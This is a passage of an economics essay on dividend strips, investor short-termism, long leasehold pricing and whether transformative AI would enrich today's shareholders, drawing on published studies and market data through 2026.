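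Trading costs are a further reason for doubt. In the 2017 version of this work, Bansal and colleagues report that for most European and Japanese contracts, the gap between the buying and selling price was larger than the average monthly return, and that it widened with maturity. An investor who traded every month would have lost money on strips that look profitable before trading costs. Their later paper therefore studies returns to maturity, which require only one trade. Costs seem to have fallen since. Gormsen and Koijen report that in the first months of 2020, the gap on Eurostoxx futures averaged 0.27 percent for dividends one year ahead and about 1.2 percent for those seven years ahead.

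### Errors that look like returns

Strip prices derived from options have a different problem, which is that temporary errors in the prices can raise the average measured return. Suppose a strip's true price stays at $4.58, but an error raises the recorded price by 10 percent for one month. The recorded returns are a gain of 10 percent followed by a loss of 9.1 percent, which average to a gain of 0.45 percent a month even though the true return was zero.

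Logarithmic returns avoid this bias. The logarithm of the price rises by 0.095 and then falls by 0.095, so the average is zero. *The Term Structure of Equity Risk Premia* (Boguth, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) applies both measures to a longer record of index options. In ordinary returns, short-term strips earned 0.88 percent a month and the index earned 0.87 percent. In logarithmic returns, strips earned 0.43 percent and the index earned 0.77 percent, so the term structure slopes upward.

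But large, real price fluctuations also lower logarithmic averages. A volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of about 33 percent a year would explain the difference between 0.88 and 0.43. How much of that volatility was real, and how much came from bad price records?

Golez and Jackwerth answer this by lengthening the holding period. Real price movements accumulate over time, whereas a recording error affects only the first and the last price. If the errors are independent, then for a holding period of h months

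measured variance / true variance = 1 + (2/h) × (variance of the error / variance of true monthly returns)

and the distortion fades as h grows. They use S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2020, almost twice as many years as the original study. Measured from monthly returns, the strips' volatility was 33 percent a year. Measured from one-year returns it was 15 percent, and from two-year returns about 13. The formula fits these numbers well. If the true figure is 13 percent and monthly data give 33, one-year returns should give 15.7. Most of the apparent volatility was therefore noise.

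With the noise removed, strips look attractive because they are less risky than the market, which is not the reason first reported. Their average logarithmic return was 7.6 percent a year, compared with 9.0 percent for the market. Strips returned 4.3 percentage points a year more than two-year government bonds, and the market returned 3.9 points more than ten-year bonds. Neither difference between strips and the market is significant. But over five-year holding periods, the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above bonds divided by volatility, was 0.35 for strips and about 0.10 for the market. This advantage is significant for all holding periods longer than two years, and it appears whether the investment begins in a recession or an expansion.

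Golez and Jackwerth also reanalyzed 1996 to 2009 using their own interest rates. They found that strips and the market earned about the same return, so the higher average return on strips in the original study seems to depend on the interest rate it used. This matters because the present value of a dividend depends on the return investors require, whatever the volatility. A higher Sharpe ratio for near dividends is a puzzle for theories of risk, but it does not by itself make distant dividends more valuable than a flat discount rate implies.

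### The same pattern within single companies

Mature companies pay much of an index's dividends next year, and younger ones will pay more of those in 2045. A slope for the whole index might therefore reflect differences between companies. Gormsen and Lazarus (2023), in *Duration-Driven Returns*, rule this out with futures on the dividends of individual companies, traded on the Eurex exchange. Their data run from 2010 to 2019, when about €4 billion of these contracts were outstanding.

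They compare alphas, the part of a return that beta doesn't account for. Alpha was about 8 percent a year for a claim on next year's dividends and about 4 percent for a claim four years ahead. At a given maturity, it was almost the same for fast-growing and slow-growing companies, so it depended on the timing of the payment rather than the type of company. Average returns before adjusting for beta fell only slightly with maturity, and the decline was not statistically significant. The result agrees with Golez and Jackwerth's.

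### Estimates beyond the traded years

None of these contracts covers the years that account for most of a share's value, so researchers have to infer strip prices for those years from ordinary shares. *Equity Term Structures without Dividend Strips Data* (Giglio, Kelly and Kozak 2023) does so with a statistical model of 102 portfolios of shares, grouped by characteristics such as company size, profitability and recent price gains. The portfolios' dividends and returns respond differently to the same shocks, and the model uses these differences to estimate the price of a claim on any future year's dividends.

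Giglio and colleagues fitted the model without any strip data, and its prices closely matched those of S&P 500 strips with maturities of up to seven years. This also addresses the worry about trading costs, because the shares behind the model are easy to trade. From the mid-1970s onwards, the slope of the risk premium was slightly upward on average, but not significantly so, and it turned downward in almost every recession. There are no traded prices to check the model against for maturities beyond seven years.

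In the newest estimate, risk premiums rise much more steeply with the time until payment. Baele, Driessen and Jankauskas (2026), in *The Implied Equity Term Structure*, forecast the cash that each company will be able to pay its shareholders, then find the schedule of risk premiums that best explains the share prices of all companies together. They infer the price of near payments from companies that earn their cash early, and the price of distant payments from those that earn it late. Using 56,126 annual observations of US companies from 1980 to 2024, they estimate a premium of 8.3 percent a year for payments 15 years ahead, 7.5 points higher than for payments 5 years ahead.

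Such a large slope deserves some caution. It depends on the cash forecasts, which combine analysts' predictions with an assumption about how fast unusual profits return to normal. Baele and colleagues report that the slope can change sign if profits return to normal much more slowly than they do in the data. They also assume that the premium either rises or falls steadily up to year 15 and stays constant afterwards. Their estimates for the first few years are negative and very imprecise, and they do not rule out a U-shape, in which premiums fall at first and rise later. That shape would be compatible with high returns on the shortest strips.

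### The fall and recovery of 2020

The 2020 pandemic shows how the prices of near and far dividends responded to a shock whose cause and rough timing everyone knew. By 18 March, share prices in the United States, Europe and Japan had fallen from their February peak, in some cases by 30 percent or more. The first ten years of dividends made up about 20 percent of the market's value. Even if companies had paid no dividends for a decade and then returned to their old path, the loss would have explained only two thirds of a 30 percent fall. Most of the fall had to come from the value of dividends after 2030.

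Gormsen and Koijen followed the futures prices through the crisis. Up to 5 March, share prices fell by more than 10 percent, while futures prices fell by a few percent for dividends one year ahead and by up to 10 percent for those seven years ahead. If the dividends of all the first ten years had lost 10 percent of their value, the index would have fallen by only 2 percent. By 20 March, however, futures prices were down by more than 30 percent for the S&P 500 and more than 40 percent for the Eurostoxx 50, with the largest losses for dividends about two years ahead.

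Near dividends still explain only a small part of the fall at its worst. Dividends from the first ten years made up 20 percent of the index's value, so if they had all lost 30 percent, the index would have dropped by only 6 percent. Since the index fell 30 percent, the later dividends, which made up the other 80 percent, had to lose about 30 percent too.

Gormsen and Koijen think a higher discount rate explains this loss in distant value better than an expectation that dividends would be 30 percent lower forever. They reason that a pandemic should hurt the dividends of the next two years more than those of the 2030s. The early phase supports their explanation, because distant value fell before near dividends had moved much. The recovery also supports it, because when Congress neared agreement on a $1.8 trillion rescue package in late March, share prices rose by about 10 percent within days,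 while the nearest dividend futures slipped a little further.

By 20 July the S&P 500 stood at 3,251, which was 135 points below its peak of 3,386. A fall in the value of the first ten years of dividends accounted for 112 of those points. The other 23 came from later dividends, whose total value had fallen by less than 1 percent. Investors had by then priced the pandemic almost entirely as a loss of near dividends. Interest rates had fallen in the meantime, so if expected distant dividends were unchanged, the equity risk premium on them was higher than before the crisis.

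A small change in the discount rate is enough to produce a swing like the one in March. In the baseline example, a permanent rise from 8 to 8.8 percent reduces the value of all payouts after year ten by 30 percent. These distant payouts can therefore lose and regain almost a third of their value within months, with no lasting news about the distant future. Swings of this size make it hard to detect news about the 2040s in share prices.

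Near strips are easier to interpret because the discount rate affects their prices less. A dividend futures price is the expected dividend divided by one plus the required return above bonds. If that required return didn't fall during the 2020 crisis, expected dividends can't have fallen by a larger percentage than the futures price. On this assumption, investors in July 2020 had cut their forecasts of dividends two years ahead by at most 17 percent in the United States and 28 percent in Europe. The 2008 financial crisis provides a rough test of this method. Between July and November 2008, the prices of two-year S&P 500 dividend futures fell by up to 25 percent, and two years later dividends were about 30 percent below their earlier trend.

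### What the slope does to the value beyond year ten

If required returns fall with maturity, discounting all dividends at the rate for near ones undervalues the distant ones. Pooled across the four markets, with bond returns included, the gap was 0.41 percentage points a month, or about 5 points a year. Suppose the baseline market as a whole still returns 8 percent a year, but claims on payouts due within ten years return 13 percent. Strips cover only dividends, so this assumes that investors discount buybacks in the same way. Someone who discounted all payouts at 13 percent would value the market at $33 instead of $100.

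Discounted at 13 percent, the payouts of the first ten years are worth $16.60, compared with $20.90 at a flat 8 percent. The actual price is $100, so later payouts must be worth the other $83.40, and s(10) rises from 79 to 83 percent. The market's return is the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by value. For it to equal 8 percent, claims with more than ten years to run must return 7.0 percent, since 0.166 × 13 + 0.834 × 7.0 = 8.0. A claim on a payment due in year 30 then earns 7.0 percent a year for its first twenty years and 13 percent for its last ten.

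The same calculation works for other slopes:

| Return on claims with up to ten years to run | Return on longer claims | Value beyond year 10 | Value beyond year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 7.0 percent | 83 percent | 63 percent |
| 10 percent | 7.5 percent | 81 percent | 55 percent |
| 8 percent (flat) | 8.0 percent | 79 percent | 50 percent |
| 6 percent | 8.6 percent | 77 percent | 43 percent |
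| 4 percent | 9.4 percent | 74 percent | 36 percent |

The last row describes a steep upward slope. If the safe interest rate is 4 percent, the first ten years of payouts in that row carry no risk premium, which is more extreme than even Baele and colleagues' estimates.

Between these extremes, s(10) changes by only 9 percentage points. The payouts of the first ten years are small relative to the price and are discounted for at most ten years, so their value stays between 17 and 26 percent of the total. The dispute over the slope therefore has little effect on how much of today's price depends on events after year ten. It matters much more for an event thirty years away, which could affect anywhere from 36 to 63 percent of the value.

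## Whether investors act on distant information

About 79 percent of the baseline market's value comes from payouts after year ten, so news about those years should move share prices today. People who call the stock market short-sighted doubt that it does, but they can mean different things. Investors may discount distant payouts so heavily that even large changes in them matter little now. They may value distant payouts properly but overlook information about them. Or some investors may have the information but not act on it, because the trade would take too long to pay off.

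Different evidence would support each claim. If investors discount too heavily, long-lived assets are always underpriced, and their owners earn unusually high returns with or without news. If investors are inattentive, public information about a particular future year predicts returns, because the price changes only when investors start to think about that year. If the obstacle is trading, well-informed investors know about mispricing but don't correct it, and it is largest where a bet against it is most expensive to hold.

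### How heavily investors discount

Haldane and Davies (2011), in *The Short Long*, a Bank of England speech, tried to measure excessive discounting. They multiply the present value of a payment by an additional factor x for every year until it arrives:

value of a payment D due in t years = D × x^t / (1 + r)^t

If x is 1, investors discount correctly. If x is 0.95, they undervalue a payment due next year by 5 percent and one due in five years by 23 percent. At a discount rate of 8.5 percent, $10 due in five years is worth $6.65, but these investors would pay only $5.14. The error can also lead investors to choose the less valuable of two projects. A project that pays $28 a year in years 6 to 10 is worth $73, and one that pays $16 a year in years 1 to 5 is worth $63. With x at 0.95, investors would value the first at $49 and the second at $55, so they would choose the second.

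Haldane and Davies estimated x from the share prices of 624 British and American companies. For each year from 1985 to 2004, they compared share prices with the dividends of the following years and the share price up to five years later. They discounted these later amounts at the safe interest rate plus a risk premium that depended on each company's beta and debt. Investors could not have known the later dividends and prices, so they used only the part that past prices, dividends and earnings could predict. Their estimate is the x that best reconciles these predictions with the prices investors paid.

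For 1995 to 2004, x was 0.938. Haldane and Davies conclude that investors over-discount by 5 to 10 percent a year, and that they price cash due in ten years as if it were 16 or more years away. But the test covers only five years at a time, so the conclusion about ten-year payments assumes that the same x applies to every later year.

The result also depends on the period. For 1985 to 1994, x was 1.001, which means no short-termism. The economist David Miles, whose 1993 method Haldane and Davies adapted, had found short-termism in British share prices between 1980 and 1988, so the two studies disagree about some of the same years. The decade with the strongest evidence of short-termism also includes March 2000, when the US market cost 175 times as much as a claim on the next year's dividends, a price that investors who neglected the distant future are unlikely to have paid.

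x also includes any error in the assumed risk premium. If investors require 5 points more than the method assumes because they see more risk, they look short-sighted. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, argues in *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?* that Haldane assumed savers want the same yearly return at every horizon, when they may reasonably want more for tying up money for twenty years than for one. This is only partly right, because the estimates let the safe interest rate vary with maturity. But they hold each company's risk premium constant across future years, and the evidence from dividend strips does not show whether that premium rises or falls with maturity.

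The think tank also suggests reasons British savers might have become less willing to commit money for long periods, including higher taxes on pension funds and wider means-testing of benefits. In the United States, Sampson and Shi (2018) find in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?* that investors discounted companies increasingly heavily between 1980 and 2013, even when the same companies are tracked over time. It is hard to tell how much of this trend reflects impatience and how much reflects compensation for risk.

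Even if the estimates are right, adding five points to the baseline discount rate raises it from 8 to 13 percent, and 50 percent of the value still comes from payouts after year 10. With a factor x of 0.95 instead, the share is 47 percent, and with a factor of 0.90 it is 28 percent. Distant events would then matter less than in the baseline, but still a great deal.

Even the 50 percent is probably too low for the actual market. At a discount rate of 13 percent, the baseline market would have a payout yield of 7.5 percent, three times the 2.5 percent that investors accept. Investors using that rate would accept 2.5 percent only if they expected payouts to grow by 10.5 percent a year. In that case, 80 percent of the value would lie beyond year 10, about the same as in the baseline.

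### Leases that end in a hundred years

Housing offers a more direct test over very long horizons. In England, Wales and Singapore, many people buy a flat for a fixed number of years, often 99 or 999, and pay almost the whole cost at the start. This is a leasehold. A freehold lasts for ever. If two flats are otherwise identical, the difference between the price of a freehold and that of a 100-year lease is the value of all rent after year 100. As a fraction of the freehold price, it is the housing version of s(100), the share of value beyond year 100. With a constant discount rate r and constant rent growth g,

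price gap = e^(−(r − g) × T)

where T is the number of years left on the lease and e is about 2.718.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, and about 380,000 home sales in Singapore between 1995 and 2013. They adjusted for location, size, age and other features. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for the midpoint of each range.

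| Years left on the lease | Price gap to a freehold | r − g that would explain the gap | Gap if r − g were 4.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99, England and Wales | 16 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 100–124, England and Wales | 10 percent | 2.1 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 125–149, England and Wales | 8 percent | 1.8 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 150–300, England and Wales | 3 percent | 1.6 percent | below 0.1 percent |
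| 700 or more, England and Wales | none | | none |
| 71–85, Singapore | 24 percent | 1.8 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 96–100, Singapore | 12 percent | 2.2 percent | 1.2 percent |

The 4.5 percent figure is cautious, because Giglio and colleagues put the return on housing at 7 to 9 percent a year after inflation and rent growth at about 0.5 percent, which would make the expected gap even smaller. They conclude that buyers discount rents more than 100 years away at less than 2.6 percent a year, and nearer rents at much higher rates. The gap for a 100-year lease is also close to 10 percent, the portion of the baseline share market's value that lies beyond year 100.

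Giglio and colleagues found no systematic difference in rent between short leases, long leases and freeholds among about 29,000 London flats advertised for rent, which suggests that flats with short leases are not worse flats. Buyers also don't seem to pay extra for freehold status itself, since leases of 700 years or more cost the same as freeholds.

This evidence has recently weakened. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British analysis with public records. They found the same basic price gaps, but the gaps disappeared when they compared flats in the same building or flats whose leases had originally been equally long. In the original study, these controls had made almost no difference. These comparisons leave less variation in remaining lease length, because a flat's remaining lease depends closely on its original one. Even so, buildings sold on 99-year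 leases may differ from those sold on 999-year leases in ways the original study missed.

*Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2025) gets around the problem by following the same flat before and after its owner extends the lease. It uses more than 130,000 extensions, most of them by 90 years, and compares the change in each flat's price with that of similar flats whose leases stayed the same. Its estimate of r − g in the distant future was about 5.2 percent between 2000 and 2006 and fell to 2.7 percent by 2024.

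At 5.2 percent, extending a lease from 80 to 170 years would raise a flat's price by only 1.6 percent, and rents after year 100 would make up about half a percent of a freehold's value. At 2.7 percent, the extension would raise the price by 12 percent, and rents after year 100 would make up 7 percent of the freehold's value. The estimates for the mid-2000s are therefore hard to reconcile with a 10 to 15 percent gap for 100-year leases, while those for 2024 come much closer to it. Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, studied older English leases with 1 to 99 years left, mostly from a time when leaseholders had no right to an extension. They also found that the discount rate is lower for more distant rents, falling to about 3 percent above rent growth at 100 years.

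Flat buyers seem to pay for rents they will not live to collect, though how much they pay is less certain than it appeared in 2014. They may also value the future differently from shareholders. A lease states exactly when it ends, so a buyer can see that 80 years are worth less than 170 without forecasting anything. Shareholders have to forecast, and could miss news about the distant future even if they value it highly.

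### Births and the demand for toys, beer and nursing homes

Children born this year will start school in about five years, drink beer in about twenty and need nursing homes much later. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007) used this predictability in *Demographics and Industry Returns* to test how far ahead investors look.

They illustrate the idea with school buses. Suppose unusually many children are born in 2004. Demand for school buses will rise in 2010, and if it is hard for new companies to enter the industry, so will profits. Investors who look far ahead buy the shares in 2004, and the price adjusts at once. Investors who look only five years ahead buy in 2005. Investors who overreact in 2004 push the price too high, and it falls back later. Births in 2004 should therefore predict returns in later years only if investors neglected the news or overreacted to it.

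To forecast demand, DellaVigna and Pollet projected the number of people of each age from population counts, birth rates and death rates. Their projections accounted for 84 percent of the variation in how fast age groups grew over the next five years, and 70 percent for years 5 to 10. They then used household surveys to estimate how much people of each age spend on 48 kinds of goods and services. They multiplied the number of people of each age by this spending and added up the results to forecast demand for each industry, using only information available at the time. For the five years from 1975, for example, they forecast that demand would grow by 2.7 percent a year for college textbooks, 2.1 percent for beer and 2.0 percent for nursing homes. Demand for toys would grow by only 0.4 percent, and demand for school textbooks would shrink by 0.9 percent, because few children had been born in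 the preceding years.

Investors had a reason to pay attention to these shifts in demand, because the shifts affected profits. In the 20 industries most exposed to changes in age structure, an extra percentage point of yearly demand growth raised the return on equity from an average of 11.1 percent to 13.8 percent.

The main test compares each industry's return over one year, adjusted for its beta, with forecast demand growth in the next five years and in the five years after that. Between 1974 and 2003, one additional percentage point of forecast yearly demand growth in years 5 to 10 predicted an abnormal return 8.9 points higher over the coming year. The figure was roughly 5 to 10 points across versions of the test. Demand growth typically varied by only about 0.6 points, which corresponds to about 5 points of return. Forecast demand growth in the next five years had no significant effect.

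When DellaVigna and Pollet tested each future year separately, demand growth predicted returns only if it was four to eight years away, and the effect was strongest at seven. This is consistent with investors who look about that far ahead. They would already have priced in growth over the next few years but would not yet be considering year 12. Each year, they would start to consider one more future year, and the price would respond to the growth they expect in it.

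The size of the effect suggests that investors also extrapolate. If they treated the newly visible year as a one-off, one more point of demand growth would raise the annual share return by at most 2.7 points, the amount it adds to the return on equity. The figure of 8.9 makes more sense if they take that year as a guide to all later years. Extrapolating would also make them too optimistic about industries with strong demand in the near future, whose shares would then do worse. The estimate for the next five years is negative, at −1.5, but too imprecise to confirm this.

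DellaVigna and Pollet also tested a trading strategy that buys industries with high forecast growth in years 5 to 10 and sells short those with low growth. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) The strategy earned about 6 percent a year after adjusting for risk. It earned more than 8 percent in industries dominated by a few companies and almost nothing in the others, which makes sense if new competitors take away the gains from higher demand. An earlier version, *Attention, Demographics, and the Stock Market* (2005), put the overall return at 5 to 7 percent.

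The statistical evidence is not very strong. The estimate of 8.9 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 17. When DellaVigna and Pollet remove whatever affected all industries in the same year, the estimate drops to 6.9 and is only marginally significant. Birth rates also change slowly. The number of American children aged 10 to 14 fell from 1970 to 1985 and then rose again, so thirty years of data contain about one full cycle. DellaVigna and Pollet accept that the returns could be a reward for a risk they did not measure. Fund managers with short horizons might also produce a similar pattern even if they know the birth figures.

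If investors treated all distant news this way, an event twelve years away would begin to affect share prices about four years from now. But births change an industry's demand by a fraction of a percentage point a year, and few investors have much to gain from studying them. An event that could transform many industries gives investors a much better reason to look further ahead.

Companies' investment decisions provide some indirect evidence that investors lack long-range information. In *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (2023), Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard find that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves. They argue that managers hold back from projects whose value the share price doesn't fully reflect. Better information would make little difference if the problem were instead that investors cared too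 little about distant profits.

### Why seeing further may not pay

DellaVigna and Pollet estimate that an investor who noticed a baby boom ten years before it affected an industry would have earned no measurable abnormal return over the next year. To profit, the investor would have had to buy just before other investors noticed the boom.

In the baseline example, the longer a fund waits for other investors to learn what it knows, the smaller its extra return per year. Suppose an event in year 12 will raise a company's later payouts by 10 percent, and only one fund knows. The shares cost $100 but should cost about $107.50. If everyone else finds out after a year, the fund earns an extra 7.7 percent that year. If they find out only in year 7, the price jumps by 8.9 percent, but the fund has held the shares for seven years, so its extra return is only about 1.2 percent a year. Management fees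 and trading costs could easily use that up.

In *Arbitrage Chains* (1993), Dow and Gorton model traders who learn about a distant event but have to sell before it happens. Such a trader gains only if another informed trader buys in the meantime and pushes up the price. That trader needs a successor too, and so on until the event. If each link in this chain has an 80 percent chance of holding, a chain of two links has a 64 percent chance and a chain of ten only 11 percent. Informed traders therefore wait until the event is close enough, and until then the price doesn't reflect what they know, which to an outsider looks much like inattention.

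Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms*, also conclude that long-term assets have to be more mispriced than short-term ones before traders correct them. Betting against a wrong price costs more when the price can stay wrong for years, because the trader's money is tied up for longer. Traders will make such bets only if the mispricing is large enough for them to earn as much after costs as they would on quick ones.

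Losses along the way can also force investors to abandon a good bet. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Shleifer and Vishny give the example of two identical contracts for German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks as security. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay in another 5,000 marks, even though the bet is now better than before. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss.

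Professional traders mostly use other people's money, and their clients often can't tell a good bet that hasn't paid off yet from a bad one. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that loses 10 percent shrinks by a × 10 percent, where a measures how strongly clients react to losses. If a is 1, the fund shrinks only by the loss itself. If a is 2, clients withdraw another 10 percent, and the fund has to sell when the shares are cheapest. Managers who expect this make smaller bets from the start.

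These theoretical models do not measure how much distant information is missing from share prices. They also don't imply that distant profits are always undervalued, since the same obstacles make it harder to correct prices that are too high. *Horizon Bias and Equity Term Premia around Earnings News* (Li, 2025) studies companies whose long-term earnings forecasts are much more optimistic than their short-term ones. Li finds that individual investors bid up shares with long durations before earnings announcements, and that limits on trading against them let the mispricing build up.

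The obstacles are greater for a bet on the whole market than for a bet on one industry. DellaVigna and Pollet's strategy buys some industries and sells others, so a general fall in share prices largely cancels out. An investor who buys the whole market because they expect high profits across the economy in the 2040s is exposed to such a fall. A fund that bought the S&P 500 for that reason at its peak in February 2020 would have lost about 30 percent by 20 March, and its clients could not have learned in those weeks whether it was right about the 2040s.

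## What transformative AI would do to the profits of listed companies

A fund that buys the whole market in the hope of AI profits in the 2040s is assuming four things: AI raises output, owners of capital get at least their present share of the extra income, companies already on the stock market earn it, and today's shareholders keep it. If any of these assumptions fails badly enough, shareholders can gain nothing even if the economy booms. Even if all four hold, AI may raise the discount rate, which would lower share prices.

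### Output and capital's share of it

Higher output is partly a matter of definition, since AI that hardly changed living standards would not count as transformative. The doubts are mostly about timing. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show that US productivity growth rose from about 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004 and 2005, more than a decade after the first website appeared. Shareholders may have to pay for AI equipment long before it raises output.

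There is also a good argument that capital's share of income will rise. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), data centers do tasks that workers would otherwise do, and the data centers' owners receive the income from those tasks. Workers' share of income is (1 − α)/N, where α is capital's share before AI, and N is all labor, human and artificial, as a multiple of human labor alone. If α is one third and AI doubles N, workers' share falls from 67 to 33 percent. Companies also add ordinary capital in step with AI labor, so output doubles. For every $100 of income at the start, workers still receive $67, while capital owners receive $133 instead of $33.

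But in this example the amount of capital quadruples too. Each unit of capital earns what it earned before, so the original capital still brings in $33, and the other $100 goes to whoever paid for the new capital. Shareholders who gave up payouts to buy it earn a normal return, which is much less than a fourfold windfall. In Caballero's long-run equilibrium, the ratio of capital's value to its replacement cost is the same with or without AI.

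To keep the savings from AI as profit, a company needs something its competitors can't copy. Suppose a company sells a service for $100 that costs $90 to provide, and AI cuts the cost to $45. If no competitor has the AI, the company can still charge $100, and its profit per sale rises from $10 to $55. If they all have it, they may undercut one another until the price is around $50. Profit per sale then falls to $5, and the company would have to sell twice as much to earn the same total profit as before. The economy produces more in either case, but in the second case customers get the benefit.

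In 2026, memory chips were one of the things competitors couldn't copy quickly. An analysis from NYU Stern cites a forecast that the average price of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, would rise that year from $3.76 to $9.71 per gigabyte. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its capital spending to higher component prices, and shares in the memory maker SanDisk were at one point up 490 percent for the year. But Samsung was already tripling its capacity for the most sought-after type of memory. A shortage that new factories can end within a few years adds little to shareholder payouts in the 2040s.

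### Whether listed companies earn the profits

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it futile to infer expectations about AI from share prices, partly because a private company might build the technology. If investors expected transformative AI within twelve months, but only from OpenAI, no share index would show it.

More of the AI industry is now publicly traded. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, and Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, expects OpenAI to follow, so forecasters can track share prices that did not exist in 2023. People who already owned the index benefit less, because the growth in a company's value before it lists goes to founders and private investors.

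A commenter on the essay argued that chip makers' shares are still informative, because most semiconductor companies are public, private rivals would struggle to displace them, and chip makers have largely gained whenever investors expected more demand for hardware. Nvidia's shares had risen about 161 percent since the commenter recommended watching chip makers' shares less than a year earlier. Comparing chip makers with other shares, instead of predicting whether the whole market should rise, also partly avoids the problem of discount rates.

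Later events mostly support the reader. Nvidia's value reached about $5.7 trillion in the autumn of 2026, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). But by 5 November its shares were down 2.6 percent for the year, while memory makers' shares had multiplied. Chow and colleagues had asked which share a forecaster should look at, and the answer changed within three years even among hardware companies. Chip prices are also better evidence of what data center owners will spend in the next few years than of what anyone will earn from AI in the 2040s.

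### What today's shareholders keep

A company can earn much more without its present owners gaining in proportion. Suppose a company with 100 shares and a profit of $100 sells 50 new shares to pay for data centers, and its profit doubles. Profit per share rises by only a third. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that the European Central Bank cites forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Croucher also reports the bank's finding that free cash flow (the cash left after investment) turned negative in 2026 for most of the large cloud providers. Companies now borrow much of the money, which avoids issuing new shares but gives lenders the first claim on later profits.

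Governments could also take a larger share of profits. If the tax on profits rose from 21 to 50 percent, shareholders would keep $50 of every $100 of profit instead of $79, a loss of 37 percent. A fall in workers' share of income would give voters a reason to demand such a tax and leave governments with less wage income to tax. Chow and colleagues think it extremely plausible that a state would try to nationalize a private company that had built transformative AI.

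Seizing one developer would not, however, take away the profits of the thousands of companies that use its product, and a government that wants more data centers has a reason to let their owners earn a return. Chow and colleagues also mention voluntary limits, such as OpenAI's cap at the time on its investors' profits. OpenAI has since replaced the cap with ordinary shares, which shows that such a promise may do little to restrain a company once the profits look large.

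Another exchange in the comments shows how much a cap on an investment's returns matters. Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI was rumored to bring in at most $105 billion. A reader calculated that it should add $1 trillion to Microsoft's value, because the market valued Microsoft at about ten times its revenue. A second reader pointed out that this multiple applies to revenue that recurs every year. A total of $105 billion can't be worth more than that today, however long it takes to arrive, and that was about 6 percent of Microsoft's value at the time. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose by about 1 percent.

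Chow and colleagues regard extinction as the most important objection. If AI kills everyone, payouts stop and it doesn't matter who owned the companies. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about how likely extinction is.

### The companies of 1968

Computers provide a test of whether existing companies profit from a new technology. US shares were worth 113 percent of a year's GDP in 1968 and 45 percent in 1974. They stayed near that level for a decade, then reached 132 percent by 1996. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that share prices fell because investors expected computers to make existing companies obsolete, while the companies that would profit from computers were not yet listed. Microsoft, for example, did not list until 1986. According to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000), companies already listed in 1968 contributed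 less than a fifth of the rise in market value between 1981 and 1996.

Jovanovic disputes the usual explanation for the crash of 1973 and 1974, the rise in oil prices, because an oil shock should hurt current earnings more than later ones. Share prices should therefore have fallen less than earnings, but the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 times earnings to 7.5 times within two years. Industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, and those that used a lot of information technology did worst. Households also saved less, as one would expect if they foresaw higher incomes.

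Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, model the fall as a response to news that new companies will arrive in 12 years and that existing shareholders will own none of them. If the old companies became worthless when the new ones arrived, the market would fall by 61 percent at once, about the size of the actual fall. This figure is s(12), the share of value beyond year 12, with level payouts and a discount rate of about 4 percent. But they add that 61 percent is the most their model can produce, and that the old companies did not in fact become worthless.

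The theory also requires investors in 1973 to have foreseen the computer boom of the 1980s, but DellaVigna and Pollet found that investors overlooked the effects of births even when those effects were only five to ten years away. Changes in discount rates explain most movements in share valuations after 1945, so they may well explain much of this one.

Old companies lost ground, whether or not investors foresaw it. Jovanovic finds that companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2 percent of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4 percent a year after 1974. Over twenty years, the first rate would leave them with 64 percent of their original share and the second with 50 percent, which is 22 percent less. Large companies also recovered relative to small ones from the mid-1980s, which Jovanovic attributes partly to hostile takeovers that forced them to adapt.

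### Why shares in a successful technology can crash

Pástor and Veronesi explain why even companies that use a successful technology may lose much of their value along the way. In their model, a few companies try out a technology whose productivity nobody knows yet. Good results lead investors to expect higher profits from these companies, and their shares rise. Because the companies are small, their failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth, so investors require little extra return for the risk.

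As the results improve, the rest of the economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth then depends on how well it works, and investors require a higher return for holding shares exposed to it. The higher required return eventually outweighs the good news about profits, and prices fall. In simulations of a fast revolution, the value of the new companies quintuples on average and then halves. Investors in the model don't expect the fall, because they can't know in advance that the technology will succeed.

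The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had fallen back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta relative to older shares doubled between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts. American railroad shares also fell more than others through 1857, soon after railroads began expanding west of the Mississippi. Pástor and Veronesi date the internet's adoption to 2002 because beta peaked then, so the timing matches the model partly by construction. But productivity growth accelerated after 2002, which is hard to explain if the crash meant that the technology had failed.

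Older companies do better in this model than in Greenwood and Jovanovic's. They can switch to the new technology by giving up 10 percent of their capital, whereas Jovanovic describes companies whose managers and staff resist it. How well today's shareholders do therefore depends heavily on whether their companies can adopt AI at a modest cost.

### The fall and recovery of software shares

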